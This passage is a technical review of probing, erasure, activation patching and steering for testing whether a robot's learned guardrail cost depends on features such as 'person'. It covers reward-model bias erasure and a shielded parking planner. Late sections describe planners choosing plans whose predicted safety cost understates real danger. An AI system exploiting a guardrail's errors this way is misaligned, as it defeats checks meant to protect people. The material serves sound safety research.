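| part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| end of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe identified where phrases ended with 83% accuracy, yet erasing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Erasing grammatical role, which had the lowest probe accuracy, caused the largest loss. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from erasure was close to zero (about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that a good probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

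The correlation is weak evidence for this, because ranking the properties by loss gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. After subtracting the loss from random removal, the correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.58, and six properties are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. The phrase results are better evidence, though they hold only for this layer and task. When BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing information about phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did.

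### LEACE

Removing hundreds of directions destroys much besides the property. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that does the job in one step with far less damage. They proved that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. ("Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function.) LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. For a yes/no label such as "person", the formula reduces to

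z′ = z − [ mᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / mᵀΣ⁻¹m ] m

where m is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents. The bracket is a single number, so LEACE moves each latent along the line that joins the two averages.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. When the original method was rerun, random removal did more harm than targeted erasure for grammatical role and for the 45 parts of speech, so those two results failed the control. With LEACE, all three passed. Erasing the 12 parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 90.2%, whereas the original method lowered it to 73.0%. Most of the original loss therefore probably came from damage to other information.

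The size of the effect still depends on the method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. The loss rose to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that also equalises the averages, and stayed at 0.69 with random erasure.

### False alarms

Suppose a guardrail has a linear cost head, so that the cost is w·z. Erasing a unit direction u gives

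w·(z − (u·z)u) = w·z − (w·u)(u·z)

The cost changes by its weight on u multiplied by how far the latent extends along u.

Suppose the latent is (person, place), as it is for agent A in the thousand frames, and w = (0, 10), so the cost depends only on place. An engineer trains a probe for "person" on frames in which people are nearly always in workshops, and gets the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). For a person in a workshop, z = (1, 1) and the cost is 10. Since w·u = 6 and u·z = 1.4, erasing u lowers the cost by 8.4, to 1.6. The engineer would conclude that the guardrail depends heavily on people, even though the cost would stay at 10 if the person left the workshop.

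Neither control would catch this mistake. In a latent with a thousand numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so removing one hardly changes the cost. Place matches person in 95% of the frames, so a retrained head could recover most of the old cost from the "person" label alone, and restoring that label would seem to confirm the result.

A probe doesn't necessarily point along (1, 0), even if the person number alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose that typical frames have latents of (4, 3) with a person and (−4, −3) without, while the rare exceptions are at (10, −3) for a person in a corridor and (−10, 3) for an empty workshop. The person number alone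 separates all four perfectly, with a margin of 4. The direction (0.8, 0.6) also separates them perfectly, but with a margin of 5, so the probe uses place even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. In general, such a probe uses a correlated feature whenever that feature also separates the examples nearest to the boundary.

They also tested nullspace projection on classifiers that don't use a concept at all, which they made by training each one only on examples in which the concept had the same value. Erasing the concept should have had no effect. But on synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than chance. In another task, the classifiers judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. The same thing happened there unless the concept and the correct answer were uncorrelated in the data used for erasure. Amnesic probing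 would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the concept.

Stopping early isn't a safe remedy. In one synthetic case, a classifier that was stopped when its accuracy began to drop had already come to depend on the concept. Changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a model known not to use the feature. For a guardrail, an engineer could train a second cost head on frames without people and erase "person" from its input in the same way. If the second head's cost changes about as much as the guardrail's, the guardrail's change is weak evidence that it uses "person".

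LEACE doesn't prevent false alarms either. In the thousand frames, the average latent is (1, 0.95) with a person and (0, 0.05) without, so m = (1, 0.9). For a person in a workshop, LEACE changes the latent from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.55), and the cost falls from 10 to 5.5. LEACE changes a linear cost only if the average cost differs between frames with and without people, so the test detects nothing that comparing those averages would miss. If the engineer fits LEACE on a crossed test set, where people are equally common in every place, m is (1, 0) and the cost stays at 10.

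### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of collateral damage in vision encoders. Its data include 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest tube, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. The researchers used LEACE to erase "chest tube" from the latents of an encoder trained on X-rays, then trained new classifiers to detect a pneumothorax.

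Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Erasing the tube lowered a linear classifier's score from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of this drop could come from losing a shortcut, since a visible tube is a strong clue to the diagnosis. But the score also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808, on X-rays without a tube, where that clue is no help.

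Their remedy equalises the averages separately among X-rays with a pneumothorax and X-rays without one. The linear classifier then scored 0.865. The corresponding step for the robot is to compare occupied and empty frames separately within workshops and within corridors. The difference is (1, 0) in both places, so erasing it leaves the place-only cost unchanged. Like retraining a head, this method needs enough exceptions to the usual pattern. The data for fitting the X-ray eraser included only about 100 images of a tube without a pneumothorax.

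### Misses

Erasure can also leave the cost unchanged when the cost does use the feature. Agent D's latent has two numbers that are unequal exactly when a person is there. The average latent is (0.5, 0.5) both with and without a person, so LEACE removes nothing. The cost stays the same, although it depends entirely on whether a person is there. A linear probe would also fail to detect the person both before and after erasure, so the engineer would have no warning.

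This gap is large in real encoders. Using four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, He and colleagues erased attributes such as "smiling" from the latents of face photographs. On the data used for the erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. A cost head with a hidden layer could use that remaining information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can remove everything a nonlinear network might use while leaving the rest intact.

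On skewed data, the erasure test can also miss a feature that a linear cost uses. With w = (9, −10), the cost rises by 9 when a person enters, but on the thousand frames w·m = 9 − 9 = 0, so LEACE doesn't change the cost.

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which features mattered. A language model had to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun replaced. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "I didn't see an animal". The task was designed so that the correct answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

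One model had an accuracy of 79.8%. Erasing either feature changed this by less than 0.1 points, and erasing their combination raised it by 0.3. Even erasing the correct answer lowered it by only 1.6 points, though the same test lowered another model's accuracy by 16.5 points, so the method doesn't always fail. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that erasing a property with few labels removes too few directions from a large vector with much redundant information. The standard classification head for this type of model also has a hidden layer, so it may use information that a linear probe can't find. Either explanation casts some doubt on the BERT result for phrase ends, where Elazar and colleagues removed only 22 directions.

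Rozanova and colleagues therefore proposed the reverse operation, mnestic probing, which keeps the directions that the probes found and discards everything else. Accuracy rose steeply as they added back the directions for the correct answer or for the two features combined, and almost as steeply for the relation between the nouns. For the effect of context, accuracy rose only slightly faster than with random directions. The comparison needs many draws of random directions, because as few as three sometimes restored the model's full accuracy.

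Mnestic probing adds nothing to erasure for a linear cost, because the cost of the part it keeps and the cost of the part erasure leaves always add up to the original cost. In the false alarm above, keeping only u gives a cost of 8.4, and erasing u gives 1.6. The method may be more useful for a nonlinear head, but it still keeps any place information the probe mixed in with "person".

The stage at which an engineer erases the feature matters too. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had made most of the information readable again. A world model might likewise reconstruct "person" from other traces in z₀. Erasing the feature from each predicted latent just before the cost head uses that latent is a safer test of the head. Late erasure can still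 fail if it covers only the place where the feature first appeared, since Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that a visual cue's influence spreads to other parts of an image classifier.

### Erasure in reward models

Reward models are the closest thing in practice to a learned guardrail cost. They score a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) points out that the score is usually a linear function of the final internal state, r = w·h + b, so the formula for erasing a direction from a linear cost applies to it directly.

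The formula is exact only at the input to the head. Nadaf split the final state of two reward models into the contributions of earlier components and multiplied each by w. The products add up to the score, but they didn't predict how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced a component's output, with average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. Changing an early component also changes what later ones compute, and the sum doesn't capture this.

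Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, erased directions just before the head in five reward models. To find a direction for length, they took correct answers to maths questions, had a language model write a wordier version of each, and subtracted the average state for the short versions from the average for the long ones. Both answers in a pair are correct and address the same question, so neither the question nor correctness can leak into the direction as place leaked into "person", though a difference in style still can.

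In an older model that favoured long answers, erasing this direction cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067 on a separate benchmark. In a newer model that had given lower scores to wordy but correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy across the five models on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method failed for the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm, apparently because the models represent agreement along the same directions as useful information.

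A guardrail that depends only on place is an extreme case of this problem. With w = (0, 10), erasing place from the latent makes the cost zero in every scene. The robot would stop avoiding empty workshops, but it still wouldn't avoid people.

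## Swapping internal states in a counting model and a game model

Erasing a feature can show that the output changes without it, but not what the output would be if the feature had another value. A swap copies the feature's value from another input, so the experimenter can predict what the output should become. If copying "person" from an occupied corridor into an empty one raises the guardrail cost to the occupied corridor's level, that is stronger evidence that the cost uses the feature than a change alone would be.

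### Copying tokens between two images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared swaps with linear probes on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. The network represents each image patch by a token, a vector of 768 numbers that changes from layer to layer as the tokens exchange information. It also has a summary token that doesn't represent any patch. In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier takes only this token as input. Huang and Chang trained the network on images of black squares and rectangles until it counted up to 10 objects without error, even on new images.

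Their method, activation patching, takes a source image and a target image. The experimenter runs the network on both, replaces chosen tokens in one layer of the target's run with the same tokens from the source's run, and lets the remaining layers finish:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ(source) for the chosen tokens,  h̃ⱼ = hⱼ(target) for the rest

If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the chosen tokens influence it at that layer.

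In one pair, the source image shows a square and a rectangle, and the target shows only the square. Copying the rectangle's token into the target changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. This is unsurprising, since the copy effectively adds the rectangle. In the middle layers, copying the square's token into the target also raised the answer to 2, even though both images contain the square, and the reverse copy lowered it from 2 to 1. By then, the square's token evidently contained information about the rest of the image.

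Huang and Chang also trained probes to read the total count from single tokens:

| Token | Layers | Count readable by a linear probe | Copying the token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | middle | weakly | yes |
| object | final | above 90% accuracy | no |
| summary | middle | above 90% accuracy | no |
| summary | final | above 90% accuracy | yes |

On the object tokens, the probe does best in layers where those tokens no longer affect the answer and poorly in layers where they do. A probe can therefore be wrong in both directions about whether the model uses the information.

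Part of the result for the final layers follows from the network's design. Only the summary token reaches the classifier after the last layer, so the other tokens can't affect the output at that point, however easy they are to decode. The same would be true of a guardrail whose cost head takes only a summary token, so a probe for that head should read the same token.

The weak scores in the middle layers are less certain. Each probe had only 750 training images for 768 numbers, and a probe with more data or a hidden layer might have decoded the count better. However, swaps with more objects suggest that these tokens hold an imprecise count. When the source had four objects and the target only one, copying the shared object's token raised the answer to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers. Copying two object tokens raised it to 3 at most, and copying three never gave 4. But the remaining tokens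 came from the one-object image, which may also have kept the answer low.

Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, all on one trained network. They suggest that the middle layers are still adding new information to the summary token, so a value copied in at those layers has little effect. They call this explanation preliminary.

### Pushing a world model along probe directions

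Unlike activation patching, steering doesn't need a source input. The experimenter adds a vector to the model's internal state and observes the output. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes an influential early case, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could decode the board from its internal states, and later work showed that adding a linear probe's weight vector was enough to make the model predict moves for a different board.

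Chawla and colleagues extended this to models that had learned two variants of the game. They changed a piece in the model's internal board and counted errors against the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A probe trained on one variant steered the model on the other nearly as well as that variant's own probe. This held even where the two probes' directions had an average cosine of only about 0.67, so a direction doesn't have to be exact to work.

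Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied steering to IRIS, a world model that predicts frames of Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, linear probes read the paddle's position almost perfectly and the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85. Zhang then pushed the internal state along each probe's direction:

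h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. The correlation between α and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions was 0.97. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, a ratio of about 16. Zhang concludes that the model uses both positions and relies more on the paddle's.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. The divergence is zero without a push and can't be negative, so for small pushes it normally grows with the square of α. If it equals cα² and the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, its correlation with α is

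√15 / 4 ≈ 0.97

whatever the value of c. Almost any direction that affects the predictions at all would therefore give a correlation of this size.

Zhang reports an untrained model and shuffled labels as baselines for the probes, but does not report the natural comparison for the pushes, which is a push of equal length in a random direction. The effect of 0.002 for the ball could therefore be no larger than that of an arbitrary push. The paddle's larger effect does show that the predictions are more sensitive to that direction, but a push of 40 may be within the normal range along one direction and far outside it along another. The divergence also measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the push should have put it.

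Steering a model in a random direction can have a sizeable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a language model towards or away from one kind of story event. A random direction lowered the event's frequency by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at twice that strength. Compared with the random direction at the lower strength, the probe's direction raised the frequency by 23.70 points when added and lowered it by 17.78 when subtracted, so steering with the probe's direction did more here than disturb the model.

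*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a precise prediction against a random baseline. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes on the agent's internal state predict where it will walk and where it will push each box. The researchers used the probes' directions to try to make the agent take a long route when a short one was available. In the agent's third layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for walking routes and 80.6% for box routes. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. For walking routes, the random results had a standard deviation of 38 points across five sets of directions, so a single random direction would have been a poor baseline.

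### Whether the probe points the right way

A push that has no effect may only mean that the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this is likely for regression probes without regularisation. If the latent's numbers are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is its covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on squared weights. Suppose one number has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a number that barely varies. With λ/n at 1, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.001.

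They tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using people's years of birth. Given a name followed by "was born in 19", the model's next digit shows which decade it expects. They took the internal states for two people and swapped only the component along a direction v of length 1:

h̃ = h(base) + [v·h(source) − v·h(base)] v

If the model uses v for the year of birth, the predicted decade should move to the source person's.

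They compared two kinds of probe against distributed alignment search, which fits v to the results of swaps. It starts with a random v, makes many swaps, measures how far the outputs are from those the source values should produce, and adjusts v by gradient descent. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors, but the probe error is on a scale where the years have a variance of 1, and the swap error is in squared decades.

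| Direction | Probe error | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction fitted to swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| probe with the best penalty for swaps | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| fitted to swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Swapping along the direction that best predicted the year changed the output so little that the error was the same as with no swap. Swapping along the direction fitted to swaps gave the lowest error, although that direction predicted the year least accurately. The typical error was still about 25 years, so this direction captured only part of what the model uses.

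The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the penalised probe's hardly changed, which gave some warning of the problem. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on held-out data, yet had almost no effect in swaps. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty based on the results of interventions. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, so it doesn't apply directly to a yes/no probe for "person".

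A direction can also affect a model's answers even when its most prominent parts have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. Removing the probe's entire direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an internal state into thousands of features, to find out which parts of the direction were responsible.

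Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers. Removing 16 features that were well aligned and to which the answer was also sensitive changed 12.1%, and removing 16 random features changed 0.7%. Removing larger sets of features that met both conditions changed up to 27% of answers. The advantage was smaller on statements not used to choose the features. On those statements, removing features that met both conditions changed 12.2% of answers, and removing features ranked highly only by the probe changed 8.5%.

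In one run, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", so the removal mainly biased the model towards "false". A guardrail test can have the same problem if a swap raises the cost in every scene.

### Swapped states that no scene produces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how fitting a direction to swaps can find a way to change the output that the network never uses. Suppose the first number in a guardrail's latent is 1 when a person is present, but the cost doesn't depend on it. The cost is 20 times the second number, which is 0 in every real scene. When a person enters the scene, the latent changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the cost stays at 0.

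Let v be (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the component along v from the occupied scene into the empty one gives (0.5, 0.5), and the cost rises to 10. The copied component comes from a real scene, but no scene has the resulting latent. The paper suggests removing the part of v that the output ignores and repeating the swap. This leaves the direction (0, 1). Both scenes have a 0 there, so the new swap changes nothing, which shows that the first result was an artefact.

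Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even ordinary swaps can produce states outside the natural range. If all real states lie within a circle of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre. In another example, adding the average difference between two classes changes a small network's answer by activating a unit that is inactive for every real input. When they move the altered state back into the natural range, the intervention no longer changes the answer.

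One way to detect such states is the Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's library for reward models uses to flag suspicious swaps:

d² = (z̃ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̃ − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural latents. A small step along a direction in which these latents rarely vary gives a large distance, so this check would catch the example with the second number. Grant and colleagues point out that a large distance isn't always a problem, because the change may lie in directions that the rest of the network ignores. A large distance is still a good reason to repeat the test with other pairs of scenes.

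### Letting the change roll forward

A guardrail cost applies to predicted latents, so a change to the current latent has to persist through the world model's predictions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this with a world model of two colliding discs that has a 192-number internal state. They wanted to change one disc's velocity inside the model, then have the model predict 12 more steps with no further input.

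They first measured how the internal state differed with and without such a velocity change in 1,024 training cases. They kept the four directions that captured most of these differences and trained a linear map to choose how far to push along each one. Before testing this small edit, they checked that the model predicted the right future when it received the changed velocity as an ordinary observation, and that replacing the full internal state gave the same future. Without these checks, they couldn't have told whether a failure came from the edit or the model.

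The edit passed in both test groups for two of three newly trained models and in one group for the third. Random edits of the same size did not pass for any of the three. Edits meant for the other disc or another moment also failed, as they should.

The intended edit to a disc's position passed the basic trajectory test in all three models, but so did random edits and no edit at all. These comparisons show that passing the test was not evidence that the intended edit worked. The shifts were small, perhaps too small to exceed the test's tolerance.

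In linear approximations to the model's next step, only about 2% to 3% of the effect of even a successful velocity edit stayed within the edit's four directions. The rest spread through the other dimensions. An engineer who tracks only the "person" component of later latents could therefore conclude that a swap has faded when it still affects the predictions.

### Swapping "person" in a guardrail's latent

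To apply this to a guardrail, an engineer needs latents from two scenes that differ only in whether a person is in the robot's path. The direction v for "person" should come from data in which people and places vary independently. The component swap works as it did for years of birth, with the empty scene as the base and the occupied scene as the source. The test has five steps:

1. Replace the entire latent of the empty scene with that of the occupied scene, roll it forward under a fixed plan and add up the guardrail cost. The rise is the full effect of the person.
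2. Swap only the component along v, roll the result forward under the same plan and see how much of the full effect it reproduces.
3. Reverse the swap, taking the person out of the occupied scene's latent.
4. Make the swap in each predicted latent just before the cost head. If this changes the cost but a swap in the current latent doesn't, the world model is losing the change.
5. Let the planner choose a plan from the original latent and again from the swapped one.

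The reverse swap is worth the extra work because, as Nadaf explains, putting a component in tests whether it is enough to raise the score, while taking it out tests whether it is necessary for the score.

The comparisons from the disc experiment carry over with small changes:

| Change to the empty scene's latent | Effect if the cost uses the person through v |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| whole latent from the occupied scene | full rise |
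| component along v | a large share of the full rise |
| several random directions, same size of change | much smaller |
| component for brightness | little or none |

In the delivery example, the person adds 30 to the corridor's cost of 2, and the detour costs 6. The swap must therefore reproduce more than about 13% of the full effect for the robot to change its route. If it reproduces half, the corridor costs 17 and the robot takes the detour. If it reproduces a tenth, the corridor's cost rises to 5, but the robot still takes the corridor.

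The whole-latent swap also helps catch a bad direction. Suppose the engineer tests agent A, whose cost is only the place number, with v = (0.8, 0.6), the direction that mixed person and place in the erasure example. Swapping along v between an empty and an occupied corridor changes the latent from (0, 0) to (0.64, 0.48), which raises the cost to 0.48. Swapping the whole latent changes it to (1, 0), and the cost stays at 0. The rise therefore comes from the place information in v, not from the person.

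A component swap can also fail when the whole-latent swap works, either because the engineer has the wrong direction or because no single direction is right. For example, Agent D's cost rises when its two numbers differ, which signals a person. Changing the first number from 0 to 1 therefore adds that signal if the second number is 0 but removes it if the second number is 1.

The last step needs a fixed planner as well as a fixed random seed. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept the world model, cost and number of imagined rollouts the same and changed only how the planner sampled actions. The planner failed when it chose every small action independently, but reached the goal when it chose one action for each step of the world model and held it for the whole step.

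A single planning decision can also determine how a run ends. Zeng and colleagues found a case where changing only the appearance made a robot fail to move a cube to its goal. When they restored the original appearance for only the first planning call, the robot succeeded. A new plan after the "person" swap is therefore weak evidence if swapping brightness changes the plan just as often.

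## A guardrail built from decoded quantities

Erasures and swaps test whether a guardrail cost already depends on a feature. An engineer can instead build in that dependence by decoding the feature from the latent and computing the guardrail from the decoded value. JEPA-Shield, the parking method by Kim and colleagues, works this way.

### From latents to metres

The vehicles park using images from an overhead camera. Kim and colleagues train LeWorldModel on recorded driving, freeze it, and then train two decoders on top of it. The motion decoder takes the planned actions, the latents that the world model predicts for them, and recent real latents. It estimates the vehicle's future position relative to its current one every 0.2 seconds, up to 6.4 seconds ahead for a car. The geometry decoder takes the patch vectors of the current image and estimates, for every pixel, the probability that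 the vehicle must not be there. Pixels with a probability of at least 0.5 form the unsafe area.

The motion estimates can be wrong, so each needs a margin. To set the margins, the researchers ran the motion decoder on 1,000 recorded trajectories that it had not trained on, and gave each trajectory a score:

R = largest value of |error in coordinate d at step h| / σ(h, d), over all h and d

The coordinates d are position and heading, and σ(h, d) is the largest error in coordinate d at step h in the training data. Conformal calibration takes the 951st-smallest score, q, and sets each margin to q × σ(h, d). If σ for sideways position three seconds ahead is 0.3 metres and q is 1.2, the margin there is 0.36 metres on either side. Because R takes the worst error along the whole trajectory, a new trajectory of the same kind stays within all its margins at once with at least 95% probability.

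The shield combines these margins with a backup manoeuvre, braking to a standstill. For each candidate plan, it checks whether the vehicle could follow the plan for 0.2 seconds and then brake without the margins touching the unsafe area. If so, it tries 0.4 seconds, and so on. At the first failure, it keeps the last version that passed, so a dangerous plan becomes a shorter drive followed by a stop.

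The planner shields hundreds of candidate plans in each of six or seven rounds and averages them, giving more weight to those with a low task cost. It also shields the final average, because if one plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average can go straight through it. The vehicle carries out the first 0.2 seconds of the shielded average and then plans again.

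### Parking without collisions

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 96 parking scenarios in each of three settings: a simulated car, a simulated tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. An episode counts as unsafe if the vehicle hits something, leaves the permitted area or jackknifes. A safe episode counts as a success if the vehicle ends within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target.

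| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| without error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| penalty from a clearance probe | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| LeWorldModel with a goal image | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

None of the full method's 288 episodes were unsafe. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% overall, or 3% in any one setting.

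Of the methods in the table, the clearance probe is the closest to LeCun's guardrail cost. It predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle along each imagined trajectory, and the planner adds a large penalty when that distance is negative. With this planner, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of episodes were unsafe in the three scenarios, so putting a decoder into the cost is not enough. The probe differs from JEPA-Shield both in what it decodes and in how the planner uses the result. But removing only the shield from JEPA-Shield, while keeping its decoders, left 34.4% of tractor-trailer episodes unsafe, which suggests that the hard check provides most of the protection.

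### What the guarantee assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that the returned plan satisfies the physical constraints at the end of every 0.2-second step with a probability of at least 95%, under these conditions:

- The vehicle has a valid braking manoeuvre at the start.
- The decoded geometry never makes a place look safer than it is.
- The final plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, meaning that its prediction errors come from the same distribution.
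- The vehicle carries out the plan without replanning.

The vehicles in the experiments replanned after every step, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a complete parking manoeuvre. The margins cover only errors in the vehicle's predicted motion, and nothing calibrates the geometry decoder. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still while the plan runs, but a pedestrian may move.

If the decoded unsafe area blocks every version of a plan, the robot can't carry out that plan, however much it would gain on the task. In the delivery example, the robot could not go down a corridor that the decoder had marked as occupied, whatever the value of λ.

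The decoder might still fail to mark the corridor. If it was trained on the robot's 1,000 frames, it could learn to mark workshops instead of people, and the shield would then keep the robot out of empty workshops. Engineers would have a better chance of noticing this mistake, because they can lay the decoded map over the camera image. The decoder's accuracy on a crossed test set is also direct evidence about the guardrail, since the agent now uses the decoder's output.

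The check doesn't cover hazards that nobody chose to decode, such as a wet floor. The filter by Seo and colleagues partly remedies this by treating disagreement among world models as a failure, so nobody has to name the hazard. However, they had to calibrate its threshold on familiar transitions alone, because nobody has labelled examples of unforeseen ones. The calibration limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that it will reject unfamiliar ones.

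### Searching for plans that pass

Exchangeability is the hardest of the four conditions to justify. The calibration trajectories contain actions that an expert or controller took, while the planner searches thousands of candidates for one that passes and has a low cost. Kim and colleagues note that their coverage result doesn't hold for all these candidates at once.

Suppose ten plans are equally dangerous, and the guardrail cost of each is independently too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the planner chooses the plan with the lowest cost, and the chance that at least one of the ten costs is too low is 1,023 in 1,024. The planner therefore almost always chooses a plan whose cost understates its danger.

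Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a general version for a driving planner that maximises a predicted score J. Let J* be the true score, e = J − J* the error, a* the truly best plan and â the plan with the highest predicted score. Since J(â) ≥ J(a*),

J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*)

If the error averages zero for every fixed plan, e(a*) averages zero, so on average the planner overrates its choice by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best plan.

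The size of the effect depends on the search. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a simulated walking robot in a maze. At each of 300 moments, eight action sequences from recorded data and eight from a long gradient search were run from the same simulator state. The world model underestimated the remaining latent distance to the goal by an average of 1.9 for the recorded actions and 17.4 for the search results. Its ranking of the recorded actions was informative, with a rank correlation of 0.41 with the true outcomes, but the correlation for the search results was −0.03. These are errors about goals, but a safety margin calibrated on recorded actions could likewise be too small for actions found by search.

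More search can make a plan worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a common planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again near those and repeats. They executed its plan after every round. On a task with a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

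That task is an extreme case, because the recorded positions in its training data were wrong by a factor of two. With corrected positions, the figure fell from 52% to 5%. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning also raised success on the door task to 88%. Replanning helps a guardrail less, because a robot can retry a doorway but can't undo a collision.

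A guardrail that rejects plans for taking the model far from its training data can miss failures, because failed plans often have ordinary-looking predictions. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a guardrail of this kind, requiring every predicted latent, with its error margin, to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration latents. On a cube-moving task, Tian and colleagues found that 95% of failed plans ended at a predicted latent as close to the training data as a real image would be.

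Tian and colleagues instead check each plan against its own prediction. A small network takes two successive predicted latents and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, and the planner adds a penalty if the planned actions have a different sum. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% without replanning or corrected data. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add the physical state decoded from a plan's final latent to the goal cost, so a plan scores well only if both the latent and the decoded state match the goal. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, though they also changed the search method and its starting plans.

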